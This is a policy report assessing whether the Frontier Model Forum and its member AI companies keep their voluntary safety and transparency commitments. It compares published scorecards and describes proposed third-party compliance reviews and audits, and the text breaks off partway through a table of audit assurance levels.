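By September 2024 the promise had become weaker. The Frontier Model Forum now wrote on its website that a global advisory board "will also" inform its work, so fourteen months after the launch it still described the board as a future body. The new sentence was more specific about who would sit on the board, including leaders from academia and civil society, but it had no deadline. It also reduced the board's role from helping guide the Forum's strategy to informing its work.

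By September 2026, the sentence about an advisory board was gone, and the Frontier Model Forum's page mentioned only an operating board of representatives from its member organisations. The plan seems to have lapsed earlier, since the annual report already lists six board members, all employees of member companies, and no advisers. Neither the news items on the publications page nor the updates that the Forum posted between June 2025 and February 2026 announce an advisory board. None of these pages reports or explains a decision to drop the plan. Stored copies of the page from the months after September 2024 would show more precisely when the sentence disappeared.

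A checker could mistake the AI Safety Fund's advisory committee for the missing board. The committee was also promised in the October 2023 announcement, with members to include independent experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience. The fund still referred to an advisory committee in April 2024. That committee was there to help with research grants and had no stated role in the Forum's own strategy.

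The grade is "not kept". The Forum could conceivably have a board it has never mentioned. A list of the board's members and the date of its first meeting would raise the grade, but only to "partly kept", because the deadline passed long ago.

There may be a decent explanation. A new organisation with one employee has other priorities, and the Forum may have found other ways to hear from outsiders. It has held regular working groups with external biosafety experts and is taking public comments on its jailbreak framework. These give outsiders some influence over particular documents, but an advisory board would have had a say in what the Forum works on, which its members would probably find less comfortable. A forum is entitled to change its mind about a voluntary commitment, but readers would think better of it if it told them.

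The missing board matters more because the members choose the operating board. Each voting member may appoint one director, according to the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which is available on Siviq, a website that republishes American non-profits' tax data. At least four of the six directors in the later annual report, those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, had jobs in policy or public affairs. The return counts four of the five voting directors at the time as "independent", but on this form the word roughly means that a director has no paid position or significant business with the Forum itself, not that the director is independent of Google or OpenAI.

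### Income and spending

The annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, but it gives spending only as percentages. Programmes accounted for 55% of spending in one year and 61% in the other, administration for 42% and 35%, and "development" for the rest.

Percentages are not much use without totals. Multiplying 61% by $3 million gives $1.83 million in programme spending, but that figure is correct only if the Forum spent everything it received. It did not in its first year, when the return shows income of $2,001,096, almost all of it membership dues, and spending of $1,026,420. The Forum kept the other $974,676, so a shortage of money is unlikely to have held up the advisory board.

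The years are labelled differently in the two documents. In the return, the Forum calls the twelve months to June 2024 its 2023 financial year. The annual report's "2024" is probably the same period, because the revenue matches and because a "2025" that began in July 2025 would have been unfinished when the Forum published its director's annual letter that December. On that reading, programmes in the first year cost between $565,000 and $626,000, and an outsider cannot get a more exact figure from the two documents.

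The return also suggests how the companies split the dues, although neither document breaks them down by company. The Forum received $2 million when it had four founding members and $3 million when it had six members. Both totals fit equal dues of $500,000 per member. The Forum was also owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024, which could be one late payment. This is only an inference, since unequal dues could add up to the same totals, but it makes it less likely that one company pays half. The Forum could easily confirm or correct it.

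In its first year, the Forum spent the most on officers' pay ($288,172), followed by legal fees ($202,278) and advertising ($165,105). High legal bills are unsurprising for a new association of competitors. No independent accountant audited or reviewed the accounts. The Forum had a conflict-of-interest policy, under which directors sign a statement every year, but no policy on whistleblowers or keeping documents. Those gaps are forgivable in a first year but would be harder to excuse now. A later return would show whether the Forum has closed them.

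The form also has a question about how an organisation makes its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public. The Forum answered that it had spent the year developing its documents, had added information about governance and membership to its website, and planned to do more, which is too vague to grade. Still, the annual report disclosed the directors' names and two revenue figures, which is an improvement.

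The Forum states on its website that it does not lobby. In the return it confirmed that it had spent no more than $2,000 on lobbying, and only in-house, which is consistent with the claim for that year. Another entry in the raw data does not contradict the claim, although its label suggests that the Forum owed a tax on lobbying. The entry records only that the Forum is an association that collects dues and therefore has to answer the questions about lobbying.

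Siviq has no later return. The Forum signed its first one in February 2025, about seven and a half months after the year it covered ended, so on the same timetable it would have filed its second in early 2026. The Forum indicated on the form that it provides its returns on request, so the next step is to ask for the second one.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors created the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million to support independent research on testing frontier models. The annual report describes the fund as a $12 million initiative and states that the Forum allocated more than $10 million through their partnership.

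The grants listed in the same report fall slightly short of that figure. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients and the second gave a little over $5.2 million to 11, for a total of about $9.2 million, which leaves about $800,000 unlisted.

Direct grants could explain the gap. The annual report mentions "direct funding to grantees" alongside the Forum's support for the fund, and the director may have added the two together, although in his letter he credits only the partnership with the fund. He may also have counted money that the fund had set aside but not yet awarded, or the cost of administering it. The Forum has not published a reconciliation, so the claim that it allocated more than $10 million is "not determinable". A gap of this size between rounded figures is not a sign of wrongdoing, and a one-page list of grants and their amounts would probably explain it.

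The tax return cannot be used to explain the gap. It shows no grants paid in the year to June 2024, even though the fund was awarding its first round in April, probably because another organisation ran the fund at the time and paid the grants from its own accounts. The Forum has now taken over the fund, so the Forum's return for the year to June 2026 should be more informative.

That earlier administrator was the Meridian Institute, an American non-profit. Its *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) calls the administrator Meridian Prime, and the Frontier Model Forum has used both names. An older version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the fund as "administered independently". In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began managing the fund directly. The Forum explains this on the current version of the page, which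 is a much better way to handle a change of plan than the silence about the advisory board.

The AI Safety Fund's move from Meridian to the Frontier Model Forum affects its independence, because companies that build frontier models now run, through the Forum, a fund that pays people to find out how dangerous such models are. Applications for the second round closed in January 2025, when Meridian was in charge, and the Forum made the awards in November. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than 100 proposals and names all 11 recipients and their projects. The recipients include Apollo Research, the California Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto. The announcement omits the size of each grant, the names of the reviewers, whether Meridian had already scored the proposals, and whether the fund's advisory committee still existed. An outsider therefore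 cannot tell how much say the member companies had in the choice.

The first round worked differently, because the fund invited researchers to apply. In April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* included Meridian's promise to announce the recipients on the fund's website in July and to post the results of their research there too. The later annual report gives the number of recipients and describes two grantees' projects. To grade the promise, a checker would need a copy of the fund's website from July 2024, because a later list would show who got the money but not whether the announcement came on time. Without that copy, the grade is "not determinable".

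In August 2024 the Forum also expected to have news that autumn about another call for proposals. The call opened late in the year, so the Forum kept that promise.

### The information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement, signed by all its member firms, on 28 March 2025, twenty months after the launch. The founders had promised a mechanism for companies, governments and "relevant stakeholders", but the Forum restricted this one to its members. The grade is "partly kept" because the mechanism exists, unlike the advisory board, but came late and is narrower than promised.

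In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum quoted its founding mandate and set out plans to widen participation, starting with a pilot for other frontier AI companies. It said it would build channels to governments and others "as needed". Its May brief (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes how a developer might informally brief a government agency on a new capability or on early findings from its own tests. Such briefings would be useful, but a company can give them without the Forum, so they would not fulfil the Forum's promise.

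Later descriptions of the agreement, such as those in the annual report and on the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page as it stood in June 2026, leave out the restriction to members. The February update came after the annual report and still described sharing with non-members as something the Forum intended to try. This suggests that the Forum had not opened the agreement to others, though a checker comparing the pages might conclude that it had.

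In the February update, the Forum reported that the agreement had done some good but gave no figures, and there are none in the annual report or on the information-sharing page.

The Forum has published two examples, both in the March 2025 announcement. It briefed researchers at other member firms on jailbreak weaknesses that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about the misuse of its models. The Forum called these briefings preliminary, and both drew on material the companies had already made public. They show that the Forum can get a message to the right people in rival companies, which has some value in an emergency. But the point of the agreement was for companies to share information they would not tell the public, and neither example shows that happening. The later update mentions "jailbreak repositories" as a kind of material, but gives no date or result, so it does not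 add a third example.

The Forum could fix this with little risk by describing one old case in general terms, without naming the companies, after the developers have repaired the weakness.

The one piece of outside evidence is Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which reported on 6 April that three members use the Forum to detect copying of their models. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), published two days later, is Bloomberg's text with the same unnamed sources. A Hindustan Times story with nearly the same headline looks like another copy, so the three reports should count as one. Bloomberg's report makes it more likely that companies use the Forum to exchange information, but it does not support the claim about safety, because detecting copies also protects revenue.

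So the claim that sharing has made models safer is "not determinable". It may well be true, since companies that receive a collection of working jailbreaks have a strong reason to test their own models against it.

The Forum also made a new promise in the February update. It had used the agreement to develop resources for reducing cyber and biological risks from dual-use prompts, and it aimed to share more about them later in 2026. The jailbreak framework of November 2026 is on a related subject, but it is for rating how serious a jailbreak is, and the Forum did not present it as one of those resources. The Forum has until the end of December to keep the promise.

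### The membership criteria

The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria sound demanding. The Forum writes that members "must provide evidence" on several points, but it does not specify who receives that evidence. Presumably the Forum does, and it breaks no promise by keeping the evidence private, because it has never promised to share it with the public. A checker still needs to find out whether outsiders can confirm that members meet the criteria.

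Outsiders can confirm the requirements that a member has to meet in public, such as publishing its guidelines on risk, because anyone can read the safety frameworks. They cannot confirm the rest, including the requirement for reviews that may delay or suspend a release, because neither the Forum's membership page nor its annual report contains the evidence or explains how the Forum assessed it. Amazon and Meta presumably submitted something when they joined in May 2024, but outsiders cannot see what it was or whether anyone at the Forum scrutinized it.

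According to the tax return, the Forum set new criteria and an application process during the year to June 2024. Its four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were already members by then, and it is unclear whether they ever had to apply under the rules they had helped to write.

The criteria have also broadened since the launch. In July 2023 a member had to develop *and* deploy frontier models, which the founders defined as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that definition would exclude nearly every company nearly all the time. A member now has to develop *or* deploy frontier models at scale, and the definition includes models slightly behind the most advanced ones. The Forum says it widened the definition to include more companies that could contribute. That is reasonable, but a checker should apply the criteria in force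 when each company joined.

Members must also commit to at least three years of financial support. If the founders' three years began at the launch, they ended in July 2026. Representatives of all four founders endorsed the jailbreak framework that November, so they are evidently still taking part, although the Forum has not published the terms.

Whether the members meet the criteria overall is "not determinable". The most important criterion concerns delaying a release, and a company could satisfy it on paper with a review process that has never delayed one. To find out whether the process works, an outsider has to compare what each company promised with what it did when it had a model ready to sell.

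## Score member companies against what they promised

Researchers have already used scorecards to compare many companies against their promises. A scorecard breaks a set of promises or good practices into separate questions, called indicators, and scores each company on them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on promises they had made. The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index mostly score companies on what outside experts think they should disclose or do, so a company can score badly on either without breaking a promise.

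### How to build a scorecard

Wang and colleagues began with eight commitments that 16 companies had all signed, which are easier to compare companies on than safety frameworks that each company wrote for itself. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The wording changed between versions. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The researchers therefore judged each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024.

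They then split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted word for word from a commitment and scored yes or no. The commitment on research into risks to society became four indicators, covering whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Using the original words stops scorers from inventing promises but also keeps the original vagueness, so the researchers wrote a test for each indicator. To pass the test on trust and safety teams, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

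Scorers also have to decide in advance what counts as evidence. Wang and colleagues accepted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. This rule is fair in that each company controls its own score, but it cannot catch a company that publishes a good policy and ignores it. The researchers gave a company zero on any indicator for which they found no adequate evidence, so a zero does not mean that the company broke its promise.

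Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole group settled the rest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure and had 89.4% agreement, probably because its researchers could write specific indicators instead of quoting a government's. Low agreement is a warning that a promise may be too vague to score.

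Before publishing, Wan and colleagues sent each company its provisional scores and gave it a week to begin responding. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 of the 100 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Some of that increase came from evidence the scorers had missed or misread. For six companies that had not submitted a report, an automated search found information that the human searchers had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators each, although people still had to remove irrelevant results.

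Finally, the scorers publish every mark with its reason and source, so that others can dispute it or recalculate the total under different rules. They should also disclose their own interests. In October 2025, Klyman took a job at Google, one of the companies in the index. According to Wan and colleagues, the scores were final by then, he stopped working on the project, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

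### The White House commitments

The 16 companies averaged 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each had 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, or four indicators.

The companies did best on marking AI-made sound and images so that people can tell where they came from, averaging 92.2%. The scoring inflated this average, because Wang and colleagues generally gave a company the point when an indicator did not apply to it, and half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images. The eight that did averaged 83.9%, still the best result for any commitment. The rule affects companies' total scores more. A company that scored 11 of 30, with four of those points for indicators that did not apply, would drop from 37% to 27% if the scorers left those four indicators out.

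The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, and none met all three of its indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The second figure cannot be right, because five companies meeting at most two indicators each would score at most 10 out of a possible 48, or 21%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, so the average is 17% if the other two companies met one each.

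Companies also scored low on the commitment to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. The average was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. A zero here is stronger evidence of failure than a zero on weight security, because a reward scheme works only if people have heard of it.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell those models. The only evidence of companies sharing non-public information with the government was OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their scoring gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it.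 This rule is generous, but it is hard to find a better one for a promise as broad as "protecting children".

The researchers describe their study as a one-off, not a regular index, and no later edition appears to exist. The study is a good guide to method, but its scores describe the companies at the end of 2024 and don't reliably show what they do now.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

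A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which people build other products. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked what the developers of such models disclose since 2023. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself and its release; and 36 concern how people use it and what the developer does about problems.

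The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Twelve companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk tests when they released their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good score comes from the model having seen the answers.

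The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues treat the fall in 2025 as a real loss of transparency, and they have some direct evidence. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. They think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies see their computing power as a competitive advantage. But these pressures cannot explain why IBM disclosed so much and others so little, so Wan and colleagues attribute most of the differences to the companies' own choices.

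However, the researchers also changed what they measured. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were based on old ones. Several became stricter. A company used to get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Stanford University (2025), where the index is based, advised reading the fall "with this change in criteria in mind".

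The companies in the index changed as well. xAI and Midjourney were new, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and without them the average would be about 45.5. The number of companies that submitted a report on themselves also fell, from 14 to seven, and the researchers had to search for information on the other six. This probably lowered some scores, but it doesn't explain all the losses. Meta submitted a report in both years and still lost 29 points, while Anthropic submitted one only in 2024 and lost five.

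The earlier rise is just as hard to interpret, because the researchers first asked companies for reports in 2024, and Wan and colleagues say that new information in those reports accounted for much of the improvement. The later 17-point drop in scores does not mean that companies became 17 points less transparent in a year. A fairer comparison would use only the nine unchanged indicators and the companies that appear in both editions.

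The 2025 edition came out in December 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported its results as news in October 2026, so the next edition had probably not appeared by then.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgement instead of counting points. For its July 2026 edition, staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. They used company documents, benchmark results and press reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They could give more weight to the indicators they thought most important. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

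| Company | Overall score (A is 4.0) | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | No |
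| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

The report gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The C is almost certainly correct, because a C+ requires 2.3 points and the institute does not round scores up. If it did, Anthropic's 2.66 would be a B-. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so anyone who relies on the text will miss that its grade fell. The fall may mean little, because the institute added two indicators and a new panel expert between editions.

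The lowest grades were for existential safety, where no company got more than a D+. This domain covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

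A scorecard that marks companies only on their current promises can reward them for weakening those promises. A company that replaces "we will pause" with "we will consider pausing" becomes more likely to keep its word, so its score could rise. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by having experts grade companies against the experts' own standard of good practice. Scoring companies against the original wording, as with the Forum's promises, would also avoid it.

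### When there is no public evidence

Most scoring disputes are about missing public evidence. Suppose a scorer checks Company C on ten indicators and finds that it has met five and failed two, with no public evidence on the other three. One of these is a promise to publish its safety test results, and the other two are about internal security, such as watching for employees who might steal model weights.

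| How the scorer treats silence | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| As a reason to leave the indicator out | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| As a failure only if the company promised to publish something | 5 of 8 | 63%, with two not determinable |

The Forum's missing advisory board counted as a promise not kept because a real board would have been easy to see. Published test results would also be easy to see, so if no one can find any from Company C, its promise to publish them should count as not kept.

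Leaving the indicators out is fairer for the security promises, because a zero would penalise a careful company that keeps quiet as heavily as one that does nothing.

But leaving out every indicator that has no public evidence rewards companies for hiding failures. If Company C removed the evidence of its two failures from public view, its score would rise from 71% to 100%. If missing evidence counts as failure, hiding a failure gains the company nothing. Scoring the company at 71% also means assuming that it does as well on the indicators outsiders can't check as on those it has chosen to publish evidence about, which is probably too generous.

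The mixed rule in the last row deals with most of this, as long as the scorer reports the two undeterminable promises next to the score. Splitting each security promise in two would also help. Company C could safely say whether it has a programme against insider theft and who checks it, so silence on those points could count as failure. Reviewers who can see internal evidence should judge whether the programme works.

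Experts who grade by judgement may each solve the same problem differently. When the Future of Life Institute's panel looked at how companies treat whistleblowers, some members found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. Employees could be content, or they could be afraid to speak. With a written rule, the experts would at least have treated the lack of reports the same way.

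### What a score leaves out

A scorecard built from public documents can show that a company has a policy, but usually not that the company follows it. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warned that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

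Press reports can expose some of the gaps. The institute's experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The White House study's evidence rule would have excluded any press report of that enforcement. Accepting press reports as evidence helps scorers detect hypocrisy, but it also makes the scores less even-handed because reporters cover some companies more than others.

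The scoring weights are another weak point, and scorers can set them without meaning to. In the White House study every indicator counts equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, makes up 23% of the total, while model-weight security, with three, makes up 10%. Few people would say that publishing a model's limitations and uses matters more than twice as much as protecting it from theft. These percentages come from how many distinct actions the White House happened to list under each heading.

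In the AI Safety Index, each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten. Readers can try other weights to see whether a ranking depends on this choice. Anthropic's first place would probably hold, because it leads in five of the six domains and trails OpenAI only slightly in the other. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud could disappear with almost any change.

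Companies may also publish whatever earns points with the least effort. This isn't always bad if the aim is transparency, since a company that discloses its security measures to score well on an index has still become more transparent. That seems to have happened with model weights. Wan and colleagues found that eight of their 13 companies disclosed how they prevent theft of their weights, and they credit the index with prompting some of the disclosures. It is a bigger problem for scorecards of safety, because a company can quickly write a good policy on whistleblowers and change nothing else. Two indicators in the AI Safety Index come close to rewarding compliance with the scorecard itself or agreement with a political position. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the other whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until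 scientists agree that it is safe.

### The companies' objections

Some companies refused to take part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. One said that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for a company that sells mainly to other businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses. Another said its team was too busy, although seven others each prepared a report in four to six weeks. A third said it did not consider itself an AI developer. This is a better objection, since it makes little sense to ask a company that builds on other firms' models how it trained them. Wang and colleagues similarly accept that some of the White House commitments did not fit every company that signed, and they recommend writing commitments for particular companies or kinds of company.

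A company can avoid being scored by declining to take part. The index team compiled reports on six companies that had not submitted their own, including Anthropic and xAI, but did not score Microsoft, which had declined. A scorecard that lets an important company opt out should at least list it as having refused.

Security is the more serious objection. Anthropic and Google have both used it to justify withholding information on some indicators. Wan and colleagues reply that their question about theft of model weights requires so little detail that answering it poses little or no security risk, and that Anthropic and Google both answered it. The reply is convincing for that question, because knowing that a company restricts access to its weights does not help anyone steal them, but it would not justify asking how the restrictions work.

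Another fair objection is that most of the White House commitments were promises to do something, not to publish evidence of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have kept promises without saying so. They defend their rule by arguing that the promises were public and prominent, that companies had spoken in favour of transparency, and that most could disclose more without harming themselves. For each weight-security indicator, at least one company had published evidence, so some disclosure was clearly possible. These are good reasons for companies to publish more, but "no public evidence" would still be a more accurate label for many of the zeros. For future commitments, the researchers suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, saying what it did about each promise.

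### What the scores imply for a forum

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores in the White House study. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The Forum, which admits companies partly on their safety practices, could cite this as proof that its criteria work.

The evidence that members scored well because the Forum selected or improved them is weaker than it looks. Membership itself earned points, since Wang and colleagues gave seven companies credit for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, largely because of the Forum. But this is only one of 30 indicators and explains about a tenth of the gap. More importantly, the six members were among the first seven companies to sign the commitments, and most are very large. They may instead have scored well because they helped to shape the promises or because they have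 more staff to write documents.

Members do less well on the other scorecards. The Foundation Model Transparency Index placed the five members it scored in the middle, behind three companies outside the Forum. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. The AI Safety Index ranked the four members it covers in the top four places, with grades from C+ down to D+. Membership is therefore a fair sign that a company discloses more about safety than the weakest developers do, but not that its record is good.

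A minimum total score would be a poor test for admission to a forum. Meta reached 66.7% in the White House study despite a zero on weight security. That zero is less alarming for Meta, which was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, than for a company whose safeguards depend on keeping its weights secret. But a minimum total would admit both. It would be better to list a few indicators that every member has to meet and have someone outside the forum score them, because the forum's own staff would be scoring the companies that pay them.

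The scoring would also have to continue after admission. After they or their parent company joined the Forum, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges to pause, so a test applied only at admission would have missed all of those changes.

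## Review evidence that is not public

Many promises remain "not determinable" from public evidence because the records that would show whether they were kept, such as a company's test logs or a forum's minutes, are usually confidential. Some of these records should stay confidential. Other industries let an outsider read such records and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors do with company accounts.

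Researchers have proposed two detailed designs for reviewing non-public evidence at AI companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how an outside party can check whether a company follows its own safety framework. In the broader frontier AI audit that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice.

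Compliance reviewers don't judge whether a company's framework is adequate, which Homewood and colleagues treat as a separate kind of review. A company with a weak framework can therefore pass a compliance review, so outsiders should read the framework as well.

### How to review one company's promise

Company A, the invented Forum member, promised to test each new model for hacking skill and then skipped the tests. Whether a reviewer would catch this depends mostly on what the reviewer is allowed to see.

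Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers, describes how a company intends to govern itself. Company A's structural evidence would probably look fine, because it has a written rule and somebody in charge of it. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows how the company puts its rules into practice. A reviewer who asked for the release approval might notice that it came without a test report. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff and watching them work. An engineer might admit that the team ran out of time. Technical evidence includes test results and system logs. If complete logs contain no test runs for the model, the reviewer can conclude that Company A skipped the tests, even if everyone interviewed denies it.

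The most conclusive evidence is also the most sensitive. Homewood and colleagues rate board minutes as moderately confidential, and test results and system logs as highly confidential. They cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. That count doesn't show how often reviewers were to blame, but giving outsiders access does carry a security risk. A company can reduce it by having reviewers read documents in a supervised room, recording which files they open, and dividing the work so that no single reviewer sees everything.

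The reviewer also has to turn each promise into something they can check. The easiest way is to grade the framework's commitments as written, but many are too loose for that. Anthropic's 2025 framework, for example, stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, and a company cannot break a promise that it "may" do something. Homewood and colleagues want companies to replace such clauses with conditions, so that a stated event always triggers a stated action. Until companies do this, reviewers should list the commitments that were too vague to judge.

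A better way is to break each commitment into controls, specific measures that either exist or don't. In one example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The controls include naming two staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a check-in meeting after every release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls for each objective.

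Controls are easier to check than promises, but the company or a firm it hires usually writes them. Company A could write a control that requires "a meeting on hacking risk before release", hold the meeting, and pass without testing anything. The reviewer should first compare the controls with the original promise. In this case, the reviewer would ask for a control that requires a test report dated before the release.

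A reviewer can also grade how mature a company's processes are, on a scale from improvised to fully optimised. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review, because the company must define several levels of performance when compliance needs only one.

No single kind of firm is well suited to all this work. The large accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and handle secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths. Consultancies, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI auditors all have gaps too. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour combinations, such as an accounting firm subcontracting to an evaluation organisation, although shared responsibility can make it unclear who answers for a mistake. Keeping any of these reviewers independent is a separate problem.

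### What the company does with the result

A company can keep the review secret, announce only that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its planned fixes. The one advantage of secrecy is that staff and managers may speak more openly. Nuclear power plant operators have a similar arrangement, in which peer review findings are confidential but a plant may disclose that it was reviewed.

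Announcing only that a review took place is arguably worse for outsiders than saying nothing, because many readers will take "we completed an independent review" to mean "we passed". A summary is much more useful if the reviewer writes it and includes the method and the caveats, since readers may suspect that a company's own summary leaves out the bad parts.

The company must also decide whether a failed review delays any releases, and when reviews take place. A company that schedules its own reviews without a fixed timetable can wait until its record looks good. Annual reviews prevent that, but staff may behave better than usual when they know a review is coming. Holding a review before each major release encourages this extra care when it is most needed.

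Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages. In the minimalist package, an accounting firm reads structural evidence, grades the framework as written, and reports to the company. The company publishes only the fact that the review took place and delays nothing. This review would probably pass Company A. The middle package adds an evaluation organisation, procedural evidence, staff interviews and a light set of controls. The review takes place every year, and the company publishes the overall result and delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. The most comprehensive package adds operational and technical evidence, more domain experts and a published summary.

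They think leading companies could manage either the minimalist or the middle package for a first review. The middle one is a much better place to start, because a minimalist review gives a company practice at being reviewed but gives outsiders almost no reason to change their minds about the company.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that reviews help. Employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management. But staff may also hold back because they fear retaliation, lawsuits or a breach of their confidentiality agreements, or because a delayed release would cost them money. Private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear explanation of what employees may disclose would help them speak openly. Reviews also take up managers' and lawyers' time, and some of the work takes as long at a small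 company as at a large one.

### The wider audit

Frontier AI auditors would look at four groups of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

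Their reason is that a correct finding about one part of a company can give a false picture of the whole. Auditors might test the public model while staff use a riskier one internally, or test a model whose filters the company relaxes a week later. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm once the company connects it to other tools. A company can also protect its public service well but its model weights poorly.

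No auditor can examine all of this in a few weeks, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each indicating how much confidence an audit can support. The costs are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Remote access to several versions of one system, a few internal documents, some key staff | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
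| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's internal workings, samples of logs, computing records, safety cases, records of decisions, staff from several departments | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release rule for this model | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
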